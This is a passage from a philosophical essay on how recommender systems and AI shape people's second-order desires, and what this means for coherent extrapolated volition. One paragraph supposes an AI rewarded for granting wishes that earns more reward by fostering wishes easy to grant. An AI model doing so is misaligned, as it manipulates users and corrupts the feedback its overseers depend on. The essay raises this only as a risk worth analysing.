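The post about the mistake wins easily, although Harriet wishes she felt no malice. The formula does not represent that wish. Brown argues that recommenders frustrate users' second-order desires because they rely on behaviour that reveals little about those desires.

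Recommendations can also affect second-order desires. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. Her frustration might arise only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in that job, and thinking about the question could lead her to endorse a desire to paint. Psychologists have found that people form some preferences only when asked about them. Brown thinks recommenders can prompt useful questions like this, but that users may draw false conclusions about themselves if they can't tell why they are seeing something. For example, a woman whose feed fills with posts about leaving the law might decide that she has always wanted to leave, when the system showed her them only because she once watched a video to the end.

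Brown recommends giving users both control over recommenders and explanations of what the recommenders show them. This would let people apply something like Christman's test in daily life. If the woman knew about the video, she could consider whether she still wanted to leave.

Brown's argument is philosophical, but an experiment could test part of it. Researchers could ask people which of their desires they would like to strengthen or weaken, randomly assign them to different recommender systems, and ask again six months later. They could then tell half of the participants what the system had shown them and why, and see whether they kept any new wishes about their desires. Without this last step, researchers would struggle to distinguish people who had learned something about themselves from people whose wishes had merely drifted.

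### Starting wishes that AI has already shaped

If recommenders and chatbots have already influenced who people wish they were, an AI carrying out CEV would extrapolate partly from the effects of earlier AI systems.

Frankfurt would say that the wishes are still people's own. Probably no one could subtract the recommenders' influence anyway. Evanston (2023), in *Perpetual Openness*, observes that however deep into the self we go, we may never disentangle ourselves from socialization and historical circumstance. If an AI removed whatever recommenders had contributed to the lawyer's wishes, the contributions of her parents, her school and television would remain. The AI might also remove her wish to paint, if a recommended video helped her discover it.

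AI influence creates a special problem for the "coherence" in CEV. Billions of people use platforms that rank posts in similar ways, and some of the agreement between their wishes may come from the ranking. If a thousand people reached the same ideal separately, their agreement is better evidence of what people want than if they all took it from the same feed.

An AI might also influence the wishes by which people judge its work. If its designers rewarded it for granting wishes, it could earn more reward by encouraging wishes that are easy to grant. Parents shape their children's wishes too, but usually not to make themselves look successful. The dean's case is closer to the AI's, since he wanted publications and made Beth want to write them.

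Mele's condition suggests a way to deal with such influences without looking for an untouched self. An AI could give less weight to a wish if some system produced it in a way the person couldn't notice and she is now unable to reconsider it. It could give full weight to wishes she keeps after learning how she came by them. This would require good records of what the systems had shown people and why. The method would probably work for the lawyer, who grew up among parents, teachers and friends and can compare what her feed shows her with what they told her. It would work less well for someone who had relied on a single AI system since early childhood, because she would have learned most of her standards for judging that system from the system itself.
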